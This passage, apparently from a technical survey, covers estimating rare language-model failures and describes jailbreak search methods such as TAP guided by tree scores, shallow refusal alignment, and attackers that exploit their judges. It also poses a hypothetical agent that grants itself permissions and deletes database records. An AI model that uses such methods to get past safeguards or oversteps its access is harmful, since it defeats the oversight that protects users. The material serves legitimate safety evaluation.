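Five steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance give a squared relative error of 45/N, so a 10% error takes 4,500 copies at each step, or 22,500 partial answers in total. A single step with a 1 in 100,000 chance gives 99,999/N, so the same 10% error again takes about 10^7 answers. Even the exact committor does not help as a progress score here, because every prefix before the decisive token has the same value. Copying a prefix with a 10^-5 chance of failure only produces more prefixes with that chance, and a run with 4,500 answers returns an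 estimate of zero 96% of the time.

The largest step dominates the sum. A thousandfold step and two tenfold steps also multiply to 10^5, but they need about 102,000 copies per step. Fifty equal steps with the same product would need only about 1,300, close to the ideal for splitting.

The second case is easy to handle another way if the researcher can read the decisive token's probability from the model. If harm follows the token only half the time, the researcher can insert the token, sample 100 continuations to estimate that fraction, and multiply it by the token's probability. Alternatively, the researcher can raise the token's probability to one half and reweight the answers. Only that token's probability ratio then differs from 1, so the weights don't spread out as they do when an altered model writes the whole text.

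| Method | Five steps of probability 0.1 | One token of probability 10^-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 10^7 answers | 10^7 answers |
| Splitting with the exact committor | 22,500 partial answers | 10^7 answers |
| Raising each step to one half and reweighting | 3,100 answers | 100 answers |

A molecular simulation offers no such shortcut, because no single movement decides the outcome.

The shortcut requires knowing which token matters and where. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a researcher could try every token at one position, with one continuation each, in 100,000 rollouts. This would probably find a token that nearly always leads to harm. Repeating it at all 500 positions of an answer would take 50 million rollouts, more than direct sampling, so the researcher has to narrow down the position first.

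### How much one token can change

The committor equation limits the effect of a single token. Because q(x) is an average that includes the term p(v | x) q(xv), it follows that

q(xv) / q(x) ≤ 1 / p(v | x).

A token can therefore multiply the committor by at most one over its probability. A hundredfold increase needs a token with a probability of 0.01 or less. By the same reasoning, a token with a probability of 0.99 can change the committor by at most 0.01.

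This gives a quick first check on any failure a researcher already has. If no token in the answer had a probability below 0.1, no single token raised the committor more than tenfold, and there are intermediate states for splitting to use. A token with a probability below 0.1 didn't necessarily raise the committor that much, because many rare tokens are just unusual wording.

### Resampling along an answer

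Several groups have measured how the chance of an outcome changes along a response by cutting the response at successive points and sampling new continuations from each point. Most used mathematics problems, with a correct final answer as the outcome.

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) shows an example in which GPT-4o solves a problem that it gets right 31% of the time. The researchers sampled 529 continuations from each token and labeled a token "pivotal" if it changed the chance of success by 0.2 or more. One word, "negative", moved the solution from probable failure to probable success, and a later token lowered the chance of success again. The model had given these tokens probabilities of 0.31 and 0.12, so neither was especially rare. The researchers found that many pivotal tokens are valid choices, rather than mistakes, that lead the model to a less reliable approach.

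Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale in *Cliff Tokens*, with seven models of up to about 8 billion parameters and 230 problems. They sampled 64 continuations from each position, which took 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors. They counted a token as a cliff if the estimated chance of success fell by more than 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors. To check that these drops were real, they sampled fresh continuations from just before and just after the first cliff in each wrong answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, 60% of attempts from just before the cliff succeeded, compared with 23% from just after it.

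Some of the other cliffs can't be real. Depending on the model, between 9% and 48% of them were tokens that the model had chosen with a probability above 0.99. Such a token can lower the committor by at most 0.01, but the smallest drop that counted as a cliff was 0.18. These cases must come from sampling noise or from a difference in how the original answers and the continuations were generated. Noise is plausible, because at a success rate of one half, about one in 360 tokens with no effect would pass the test. Ko and colleagues found that these cliffs were the least useful for training. They attributed this to the model's near-certainty about the tokens, but noise would have the same effect.

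A sharp drop doesn't always settle the outcome. Of the 358 answers with at least one cliff, 32.4% still ended correctly. In one of them, the chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic.

Such jumps are much more common in some tasks than in others. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on seven tasks. At each position they also tried the other likely tokens, generated 30 continuations for each, and used a statistical model to look for sudden changes in the distribution of final answers. They found at least one such change in 63% of answers to a puzzle about the last letters of names, 27% to 43% of answers to mathematics and knowledge questions, 7% of short stories, and none of the answers to a coin-flip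 puzzle. Some of the decisive tokens looked trivial, such as an opening parenthesis, so they would be hard to guess in advance.

In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) cut answers at successive fractions of their length and sampled 100 new endings from each cut. They looked for critical windows, where the chance of reaching the original final answer rises by more than 0.5 from one cut to the next. On a set of mathematics problems, these windows appeared in 42.2% of answers from Llama-3.1-8B, 30.2% from Phi-3 and 16.6% from Qwen-2.5-7B. Answers with a window were correct less often. Question difficulty may explain part of this association, because when a model always gives the same answer to an easy question, the chance of reaching that answer is high from the start and cannot rise by more than 0.5.

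For long reasoning, the sentence is a more practical unit than the token. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 continuations from each sentence of 20 solutions that averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered something changed the final answer more than sentences that carried out calculations. In one solution, the expected accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model began a new and better calculation. Forcing the model to answer immediately at that point misses the change, because the calculation has only just begun. Estimating a committor therefore requires continuations that include the rest of the reasoning.

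*Thought Branches* (2025) reports that when researchers remove a sentence, reasoning models often produce the same idea again later. The committor of the shortened prefix is still correct, but a small change from the original value doesn't prove that the idea was unimportant.

These studies show that abrupt changes are common in text, but they measured common outcomes. The Phi-4 researchers collected training data only from questions with success rates between 20% and 80%, and Bigelow and colleagues tried only alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5%. If a token raised the chance of failure a thousandfold, from 10^-6 to 10^-3, a sample of 64 continuations would almost always contain no failures, whether it was taken before or after that token.

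### Where a refusal is decided

For harmful requests, the first few tokens seem especially important. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2 and Gemma with the same models before safety training. They gave each pair the same harmful answers and measured how much the next-token probabilities differed at each position. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. The safety-trained Llama-2 opened with one of two stock refusals on 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. Without safety training, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but forcing its answers to begin with a stock refusal reduced this to between 2.1% and 16.4%.

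Qi and colleagues also measured something close to a committor curve. They gave the safety-trained models more and more of an existing harmful answer to continue, and the share of harmful results rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. Harmful answers from such models are rare mainly because the models rarely get past the opening, which leaves few intermediate states to copy. This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues' splitting method had little or no advantage on two of their three harmful topics.

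If the opening is decisive, a researcher can read its probability directly from the model. *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) computes the probabilities of a small set of refusing and agreeing openings without generating an answer, using about as much computation as producing one token. It uses the difference to detect harmful prompts, not to predict failure, and a harmful prompt that the model reliably refuses gets a high score despite its low failure probability. To estimate the failure probability, a researcher would multiply each agreeing opening's probability by its committor and add the results. As with a pruned token tree, this gives only a lower bound. The upper bound is of little use, because even if stock refusals cover 96% of answers, the remaining 4% far exceeds a failure rate of 10^-5.

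Later training methods are designed to extend the effect of safety training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its staged training raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0, compared with a standard method. If a harmful answer then has to overcome suppression at many positions instead of a few, failures should become rarer and splitting should become more useful for measuring them.

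Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so the decision could come later. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each chain. Once the chain was fixed, the answers varied much less. For 32 prompts where different chains led to opposite outcomes, they then cut the chains after each sentence and sampled ten continuations per cut. With a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs), the outcome was often settled by the end of the first sentence. For one request, two opening sentences with almost the same wording led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. With GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually.

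In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that the decision whether to refuse came earlier in the reasoning, including for GPT-OSS-20B. They cut eight chains of thought per prompt at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their length and sampled eight final answers from each cut. By 20%, answers from the same cut usually agreed on whether to refuse. The two results are compatible because Ri and colleagues averaged over all their prompts, while Yamaguchi and colleagues picked prompts where the reasoning made the most difference.

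Ri and colleagues also predicted refusal from the activations at the first token of the reasoning, with a ranking score of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The prediction mostly distinguishes between prompts, so it helps little in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

Neither study shows that rare failures are decided early. In a separate test, Ri and colleagues call the outcome "locked" when the refusal rate is at least 95% or at most 5%. Prefixes with failure probabilities of 4% and 10^-6 both count as locked, though the second is 40,000 times less likely to fail. A chain of thought could move between these probabilities and still count as locked throughout.

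### Failures that build up

Bayes' rule describes sudden and gradual failures in the same way. The odds of failure at a prefix are

q(x) / (1 − q(x)) = [p / (1 − p)] × [how many times more common x is among failures than among safe answers],

where p is the failure probability at the prompt. For p = 10^-5, a prefix has to be about 100,000 times more common among failures before its committor reaches one half. One token can supply the whole factor, or many tokens can each supply a little.

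*Blink of an eye* covers both possibilities. In its model of harmful requests, safe answers always begin with a refusal, so the first few tokens distinguish them from harmful ones. In another example, answers are random walks of two types. If the rare type steps up with probability 0.6 and the common type with probability 0.4, each step up multiplies the odds of the rare type by 1.5, and each step down divides them by 1.5. When the rare type has a starting probability of 10^-5, a walk of that type takes about 142 steps on average to reach even odds. No single step is decisive, and a splitting program could copy promising walks all along the way.

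Conversations and agent runs can contain such intermediate states even if a single token decides each action. Suppose an agent gives itself extra permissions in one run in 100, uses them to open a live database in one in 100 of those runs, and then deletes records in one in ten of those. The total probability is again 10^-5, but a program can save and copy the runs that have completed the first or second action. The formula gives a relative variance of 207/N, so splitting would take about 62,000 partial runs for a 10% error. In a conversation, a user's successive messages can create similar stages.

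However, a long run doesn't guarantee intermediate states. *Blink of an eye* cites a demonstration by Anthropic in which Claude abruptly stopped coding and began looking at pictures of Yellowstone. If nothing earlier in such a run makes the switch more likely, copying the run at earlier actions doesn't help the search.

### A cut-point test

A small experiment before the main run can show which kind of failure a researcher is dealing with:

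1. Collect a few failed answers. If ordinary sampling produces none, a less safe copy of the model can write them.
2. Cut each answer at about ten points and let the original model write 100 complete continuations from each.
3. Plot the share of failures against position, on a log-odds scale.
4. Where the curve jumps between two cuts, cut halfway between them and repeat until the jump is down to a single token.

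Five failed answers with ten cuts each take 5,000 continuations, and locating a jump within a 50-token gap takes up to six more cuts. The "Phi-4 Technical Report" uses the same kind of repeated halving. Halving can miss a rise that a later fall cancels, since the two ends of the stretch then look alike. Each large jump is also worth confirming with fresh continuations.

If none of 100 continuations fails, the committor is probably below 3%, but the plot can't show how far below. For a failure with a probability of 10^-5, most of the rise may therefore be invisible. If every token in the stretch with no sampled failures had a probability of at least 0.1, no single token there can have raised the committor more than tenfold. A token with a probability of 10^-4 could account for most of the rise, or it could just be an unusual choice of word.

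If the curve rises over several cuts, splitting is promising, and the checkpoints belong where the curve rises. If the curve jumps at the same token in every failed answer, the researcher can read that token's probability or raise it. If the jumps occur at different tokens from answer to answer, a proposal that changes many token probabilities is a better choice because it doesn't require a list of decisive tokens.

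We need several failed answers because failures can happen in different ways. Even if five independently sampled failures all show the same pattern, up to 45% of failures could show a different pattern, at 95% confidence. Five failures written by an altered copy of the model are even weaker evidence of how the original model fails.

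## Searching over prompts

The methods so far fix a prompt and search among the model's possible answers. Red teams more often change the prompt, looking for one with a high failure probability. The committor still applies, because its value at the empty answer is this probability. In this section, x is a complete prompt and q(x) is its failure probability.

The dynamics do not carry over. Physical forces move a molecule from one configuration to the next, and a model draws each token from probabilities it has computed, but no such law leads from one prompt to another. An attacker edits the prompt in whatever way seems to help, as an optimiser would. How often this succeeds depends on the attacker's skill as well as on the model. "How likely is a failure?" has an answer only after the researcher has fixed a distribution D of prompts:

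P = Σ_x D(x) q(x).

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* notes that the risk in deployment may be an average of this kind, but fixes the prompt to isolate the problem of rare answers. The table uses made-up numbers for three prompts to show what happens when the prompt varies.

| | Ordinary question | Blunt harmful request | Disguised harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users' prompts, D(x) | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
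| Failure probability, q(x) | 10^-9 | 10^-4 | 0.5 |
| Share of all failures | 0.2% | 16.6% | 83.2% |
| Best mix for finding a failure | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Best mix for estimating P | 74.7% | 23.6% | 1.7% |

Here P is about 6 × 10^-7. If someone posts the disguised request online and its share rises to 0.01%, P rises more than eightyfold, even though the model hasn't changed. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives such shifts as a main reason to study failures too rare to appear in training.

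### Finding a failure and estimating its frequency

The last two rows of the table follow from results that Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, derived for simulated robots and cars. The fastest way to find a failure is to try the input with the highest q(x) repeatedly. In the example, this takes two attempts on average. For estimating P by importance sampling, the best proposal draws each input with probability proportional to

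D(x) √q(x).

The conditioned process, which gives an exact answer from a single trajectory, uses q instead of its square root. It controls every random step, but here the researcher chooses only the prompt and the model's answer remains random, so some noise is unavoidable. The square root gives more attempts than q would to common prompts that rarely fail, because a failure on one of them would change the estimate a lot. In the example, the best mix needs about 500,000 answers for a 10% error, and direct sampling needs about 166 million.

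Drawing prompts in proportion to D(x)q(x), the mix found among actual failures, has exactly the same variance as direct sampling. It uses most of the attempts on the disguised request, whose failure rate is easy to measure, and too few on the other two. The same mix is useful for collecting typical failures to study or train on. *SecureForge* (2026) targets this mix when searching for prompts that lead models to write insecure code. A language model repeatedly rephrases a prompt, and the program accepts or rejects each version according to its failure probability times the probability that a user would enter it. The method assumes that the model is as likely to rephrase one prompt into another as to do the reverse. If the model tends to make prompts longer, for example, the collection will contain too many long ones.

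### Failure predictors for simulated agents

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested both tasks on agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. One agent drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall, and the other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell. The starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the initial posture, correspond to the prompt.

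They trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. This probability is the committor at the start of an episode. The finished humanoid agent fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, and its training had taken fewer than 300,000, so it had produced almost no examples of falls. They therefore trained the network on data from earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. To find a failure, the program drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

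| Task | Episodes, direct sampling | Episodes, with predictor | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a crash (driving) | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Find a fall (humanoid) | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |
| Estimate the crash probability | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
| Estimate the fall probability | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. The last two give the number of episodes needed to put 95% of estimates within a factor of three of the reference value. The same predictor helped much more with finding failures than with estimating their probability, because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to cover all the important ways to fail. With the predictor's training time included, the search was still 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

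Uesato and colleagues point out that making every predicted risk ten times too high would change neither the ranking nor the importance-sampling proposal. They also warn that the input with the highest predicted risk may not be dangerous, so they chose inputs from random batches instead of searching for the overall maximum. To safeguard the estimate, they suggest running direct sampling alongside and using its result if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of sampling.

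For language models, saved versions from earlier in training could serve as the weaker agents, but only if old and new versions fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This usually found failures faster than random testing, but one humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those conditions and still fell in others. Safety training could similarly remove the failures that developers know about from a language model and leave others.

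### Scoring a prompt by its likely openings

Kapoor and colleagues score prompts using the pruned token tree that Gross and colleagues developed, with a threshold of 99% and at most two tokens per step. After eight steps the tree has at most 256 possible openings of an answer. A language model judges whether each opening is harmful, and the prompt's score is the total probability of those that are.

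They applied this to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. All four models refused every request under greedy decoding, but Mistral-7B scored 0.211, while the two Qwen2.5 models scored 0.004 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.002.

To check whether the score predicts complete harmful answers, they combined 30 of the requests with 18 known ways of disguising a request. They sampled 100 full answers for each of the 540 resulting prompts and used a different classifier to judge them. The rank correlation between the score and the share of harmful answers was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.72 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.61 for Mistral-7B and 0.53 for Llama-3.1-8B. The relationship remained positive after they adjusted for differences in effectiveness among requests and among disguises.

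Choosing the highest-scoring disguise for each request produced 2.6 to 7.4 times as many harmful answers as choosing one at random. Part of this gain may not depend on the tree, since always using the disguise that works best on average would also beat a random choice.

Computing the score with a full tree takes 255 next-token calculations, about as many as one answer of ordinary length, but can require 256 judgements. Eight complete answers would need more text but only eight judgements, and they would show whether the model follows through. The tree's main advantage is for small probabilities. It can distinguish 0.002 from 0.02, while eight answers would usually show no failures in either case.

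Kapoor and colleagues then used the score inside an existing automated attack, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). A second language model writes variations of a prompt, the program keeps the most promising ones, and the process repeats, trying up to 12 prompts in total. The program normally chooses which prompts to keep using a judge's ratings of the replies, but the new version uses the tree score instead. A search succeeds if at least one of its prompts gets a reply that the judge rates 10 out of 10.

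| Target model | Judge guides the search | Tree score guides the search | Tree score also picks the final prompt | At least one of the two searches succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0% | 58.3% | 24.1% | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2% | 73.3% | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3% | 38.3% | 17.5% | 51.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.8% | 62.5% | 36.7% | 74.2% |

The tree score did better on three of the four models, but the evidence that it is a better guide is weak. The largest difference was on the DeepSeek model, where 21 of 120 runs succeeded only with the tree score and 10 only with the judge. A split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time if the two were equally good. With a second attack method, which revises one prompt at a time, the tree score was ahead on only one model (21.2% against 20.3% on Qwen2.5-7B) and was 10 points behind on Mistral-7B.

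When the tree score was also used to pick the one prompt for the final attack, success fell to between 17.5% and 36.7%. The search had usually found a working prompt, but the score ranked another one higher. A prompt can lead the model to start in a helpful tone and then give a vague or harmless answer, which a score based on eight tokens cannot detect. Letting the judge pick the final prompt necessarily restored all the lost successes, because the same judge defined success. A different judge would be needed to find out how many of the chosen prompts really work.

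The last column shows that the two searches found partly different failures. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the tree score and the judge are useful together. But running both searches uses twice the budget of one, and a second judge-guided search would also have found something new, because the attacking model writes different prompts each time. If all requests were equally hard, two independent judge-guided searches would together succeed on 81.5%, 87.2%, 55.6% and 88.3% of runs for the four models in the table, more than the combined searches achieved. If instead the judge-guided search always succeeded on some requests and never on the rest, a second one would add nothing. The truth is probably in between, so the reported figures can't show whether the gain came from the second score or just from the second attempt. Kapoor and colleagues used four random seeds for the TAP searches,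 so they may already have the runs needed to compare their combination with two judge-guided searches. The Llama figures in the last column also fit 51 pairs of runs better than the stated 120.

### Why a search exploits its own score

The poor final choices are an example of a general problem. Any score is the true value plus some error, so the highest score in a large set tends to belong to a prompt with a large positive error. If true values and errors are normally distributed with the same spread, half of the winner's apparent lead is error, on average. If the errors are spread twice as widely as the true values, the share is 80%.

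Random error alone can make a prompt seem much more likely to cause failures than it is. If 1,000 prompts all have a true failure probability of 0.1, and each is estimated from eight answers, the highest estimate will be 0.5 or more about 99% of the time. Sampling new answers to the prompt with the highest estimate corrects this mistake, because the new random errors are independent of the ones that led to its selection.

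New answers do not help if the score is consistently wrong. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 makes the model fail, and one in 1,000 leads to a harmless answer that the judge always marks as harmful. A search through a million prompts will find about 100 real failures and 1,000 false ones, and nothing in the search favors the real ones. If the developer then fixes 99 of the 100 real failures, almost everything the search returns will be a mistake by the judge. Exploitation therefore becomes more serious as real failures become rarer.

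Splitting and importance sampling use weights to correct for a bad score, but a search for the highest score has no such correction.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a case from Rainbow Teaming, a project that automatically generated varied attack prompts. The evaluator began to mark safe answers as unsafe, and the search concentrated on the prompts that caused this error. The researchers replaced the evaluator's scores with a judge that compared answers, which was harder to exploit.

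Training an attacking model on a score creates the same incentive. In early experiments for *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), attackers trained on a single automatic detector wrote simpler attacks and exploited the detector more often. When training used varied goals and judging instructions, the researchers found no significant exploitation. Training raised the attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goals it had trained on, and from 21% to 29% on new kinds of goals scored by detectors it had not trained on. The second gain could be smaller because of the new goals or the new way of scoring.

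Even simple repetition can exploit a judge's errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined tests that count an attack on a request as successful once the judge flags any answer. In one comparison, best-of-N, an attack that tries many variations, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

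### Rare events over a chosen distribution of prompts

A search for the worst prompt can contribute to an estimate of P if the researcher tracks how common each prompt is. Wu and Hilton show that if a search draws prompts from a distribution R, and the researcher can compute both D(x) and R(x) for every prompt drawn, then weighting each failure by D(x)/R(x) gives an unbiased estimate of P. Any red-teaming method that meets these conditions can serve as an importance sampler.

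Wu and Hilton tested the idea on transformers with one, two and four layers. The prompts were sequences of independently drawn tokens, such as random Python fragments or strings of capital letters after "She screamed". The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top prediction. The models decoded greedily, so q(x) was always 0 or 1, and all the randomness came from the prompt. They chose target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, measured those probabilities with about 4.3 billion random prompts, and then gave each method only 65,536 model calls per target token.

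Two of the methods were importance samplers. One raised the frequency of individual tokens that tended to favour the target, and the other changed one token of the prompt at a time, using a procedure adapted from a known attack. The other two methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary prompts and extrapolated it into the rare region, without searching for a failure. The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different prompts as if they were independent, so that n prompts yield n² artificial activations.

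Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition. The simpler extrapolation was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it can estimate the probability of an output even when no search can find an input that produces it. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is computationally infeasible, but we can estimate the probability of that hash as one in 2^256 by treating the output as random.

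*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, by Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu, applies multilevel splitting to the same models and tokens. Prompts are awkward for splitting because changing a single token can change the model's output abruptly. The method therefore works on the activations just before the model's output layer, where small moves are possible:

1. Collect activations from ordinary prompts and fit a smooth, heavy-tailed distribution to them.
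2. Draw a population of artificial activations from this distribution.
3. Score each by how far the target token's output score lies above or below the best other token's.
4. Run adaptive splitting with this score, moving the copies at random, until the target token wins.

For the rarest tokens, input-space importance sampling often found no failures and returned an estimate of zero. The splitting method largely avoided this problem. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities to fit a correction to each method's estimates, which also replaced the zeros. This probably explains why their ranking seems to contradict these results. Parulekar and Liu left out the correction because nobody would know the true probabilities in practice.

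When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting performed best on the one-layer and four-layer models and at least as well as the alternatives on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate, so a developer checking for catastrophic failures might prefer it.

The splitting estimate is unbiased only for the fitted distribution of activations, and only if the random moves explore it fully. If the fit is poor in the rare region, more samples will not help. The method may also reach activations that no text can produce, and even when it succeeds, it does not give developers a prompt to examine. Parulekar and Liu tested it only on models with up to four layers and on single-token failures.

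### Two attempts with realistic models

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, consider a population of users in which a fraction η are attackers. They estimate the probability of failure as

P ≈ η × (success rate of the attackers),

which assumes that everyone else contributes almost nothing. The attackers are a language model that rewrites its prompts for up to 20 turns against Llama-3.1-8B. The estimator is a form of splitting. Its progress score comes from the internal activations of the judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, and a correction factor measured on labelled examples converts "high score" into "actual failure".

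For η of at least one in 1,000, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so this comparison can't establish that the estimates are accurate to within 2.6%. When the researchers switched to another style of attack but kept the old correction factor, the error was about 42%. Measuring the factor again reduced the error to 2.9%.

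The failures in this test are rare only because η is small. The attackers succeeded between 5% and 25% of the time, and measuring a rate of 10% to within a tenth of its value takes about 900 direct attempts. A researcher could then multiply the measured rate by η, without any rare-event method. The largest uncertainty is in η, which the researcher has to assume. This calculation also leaves out failures among other users, which can matter. If η is one in 1,000 and attackers succeed 10% of the time, a failure rate of one in 10,000 among everyone else would double the total.

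Wang and colleagues also prove that, with 95% confidence, the splitting estimate is at most 20 times the true probability of the event it tracks, no matter when the researcher stops the run. The result does not limit underestimates, which are usually the greater danger in a safety test.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) instead constructs its own prompt distribution. Its method, RARETRAP, needs only the target model's answers. It draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and uses a fixed formula to convert them into 40 points in the embedding space of a small second model, the surrogate, where each token has a position. RARETRAP then replaces each point with the nearest token to form the prompt. Small changes in the 200 numbers tend to change only some of the tokens, which gives prompts something like the continuous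 motion of a molecule. RARETRAP applies splitting to the numbers, moving through levels that each contain about a tenth of the previous one.

The failures in this study are excessively long or repetitive answers, which waste compute but do no direct harm. The table gives the results for two closed models, with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate.

| Model and reasoning setting | Minimum length of answer (tokens) | Estimated probability | Prompts used |
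|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 | 2.3 × 10^-4 | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 | 3.4 × 10^-4 | 3,700 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 | 1.3 × 10^-2 | 1,900 |

Splitting was useful for Claude. At the high setting, 3,700 direct samples would contain just over one failure on average, giving an error of about 90%, compared with about 17% for splitting under ideal conditions. Splitting was less necessary for GPT-5.4, since 1,900 direct samples would already contain about 25 failures. The splitting results agreed with direct sampling on four combinations of open model and failure type.

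At the 20,000-token limit, GPT-5.4's estimated failure probability is about 39 times Claude's. But the models ran at different reasoning settings, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the original prompts to Claude. Among the prompts that weren't blocked, Claude's failure rate would be about 1.2 × 10^-3, still about a tenth of GPT-5.4's. In nearly all GPT-5.4 failures, hidden reasoning used up the entire limit, so the user would have received no answer.

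These probabilities apply to the constructed prompts, which real users are unlikely to type. Changing only the surrogate lowered the estimate for Nemotron-Nano-9B from 0.545 to 0.0093. Phi-4-reasoning produced more than 20,000 tokens for each of 200 initial prompts, whichever surrogate supplied them. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a common reference for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the problem occurs in use. Even this comparison is limited, because a different surrogate could change the order of the models.

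### Conversations and the attacker's policy

In a conversation, the committor also depends on how the user responds, so the researcher needs a rule for what the user writes next instead of a distribution of single prompts. *There are Levels to It* (2025) describes the conversation as a Markov decision process, a random process in which someone chooses an action at each step. The state is the transcript s, the action is the user's next message u, and the target model's reply a determines the next state.

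A policy π(u | s) gives the probability that the user writes u after the transcript s. With the policy fixed, the conversation is an ordinary random process again, with a committor that satisfies

q_π(s) = Σ_u π(u | s) Σ_a p(a | s, u) q_π(s, u, a).

An ideal attacker would always choose the most effective message, which replaces the average over u with a maximum:

q*(s) = max_u Σ_a p(a | s, u) q*(s, u, a).

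The attacker controls the messages, but the model's replies still follow their own probabilities.

Suppose that at some point in a conversation an ordinary follow-up message leads to a harmful reply 1% of the time and a cleverer one does so 30% of the time. A user who thinks of the clever message once in 100 attempts, and otherwise sends the ordinary one, has a 1.3% chance of getting a harmful reply at the next turn. An ideal attacker, who always sends the clever message, has a 30% chance. If each can try up to ten times and earlier refusals don't affect later replies, the chances of at least one harmful reply rise to 12% and 97%. All four figures are correct committors for the same model and transcript, under different assumptions about the user and the number of attempts.

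*Value Probes* (2026) uses equations of this kind to guide automated red teaming. A probe reads the target model's activations and estimates how promising each branch of a conversation is, and a search program uses these estimates to choose which branches to continue. The paper defines one value for the messages that its auditing model would write and another for the best possible next message. It discounts both values for each turn, so they are no longer probabilities of success. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, certain success five turns away would have a value of 0.59, and a slow, reliable route would rank below a faster one.

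A probe trained on conversations with one attacker estimates the committor for that attacker. It may give a transcript a low value only because that attacker never found the right next message. When the values are estimates, the maximum in the second equation has the opposite problem, because it tends to select messages whose values are too high.

The definition should also include the attacker's budget. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures misuse of AI agents by the probability that an attacker completes every phase of a harmful task before running out of turns and strategies. This probability is a committor with a deadline, where success is the target set and an exhausted budget is the reference set.

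## Checking and reporting the estimate

A guided search usually estimates a probability too small to confirm by counting failures, so the evaluator has to look for signs of error in the run itself and in comparison runs. Four faults are common.

| Fault | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The sample lacks the rare answers that carry very large weights | Most runs agree on a low value, and an occasional run is far higher | Many independent runs, averaged with none left out |
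| The search never visits one of the routes to failure | Often none, and the effective sample size looks healthy | A second proposal or progress score, built differently |
| Nearly all the failures descend from one early prefix | Few distinct ancestors at the first checkpoint | More starting answers and independent runs |
| The researcher tuned the progress score on the test prompts | Accuracy drops on new prompts | Separate prompts for tuning and testing |

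### Runs that agree on the wrong number

Suppose a failure has a probability of 10^-6, and a method returns 10^-7 in 19 runs out of 20 and 1.81 × 10^-5 in the other. The method is right on average, but an evaluator who makes five runs has a 77% chance of getting 10^-7 every time. The estimates would then look precise because they agree, even though they are ten times too low.

Large overestimates are less common, because the 20-fold limit from *SCARCE* holds, with 95% confidence, for any estimate that can't be negative and is right on average. An unusually high run is therefore evidence, and the evaluator shouldn't discard it as an outlier. Taking the median of the runs, which is 10^-7 here, would in effect discard it too. Within a single run, it is a warning sign if the largest weight supplies much of the estimate. If one answer supplies half the total, the next run could easily give a very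 different result.

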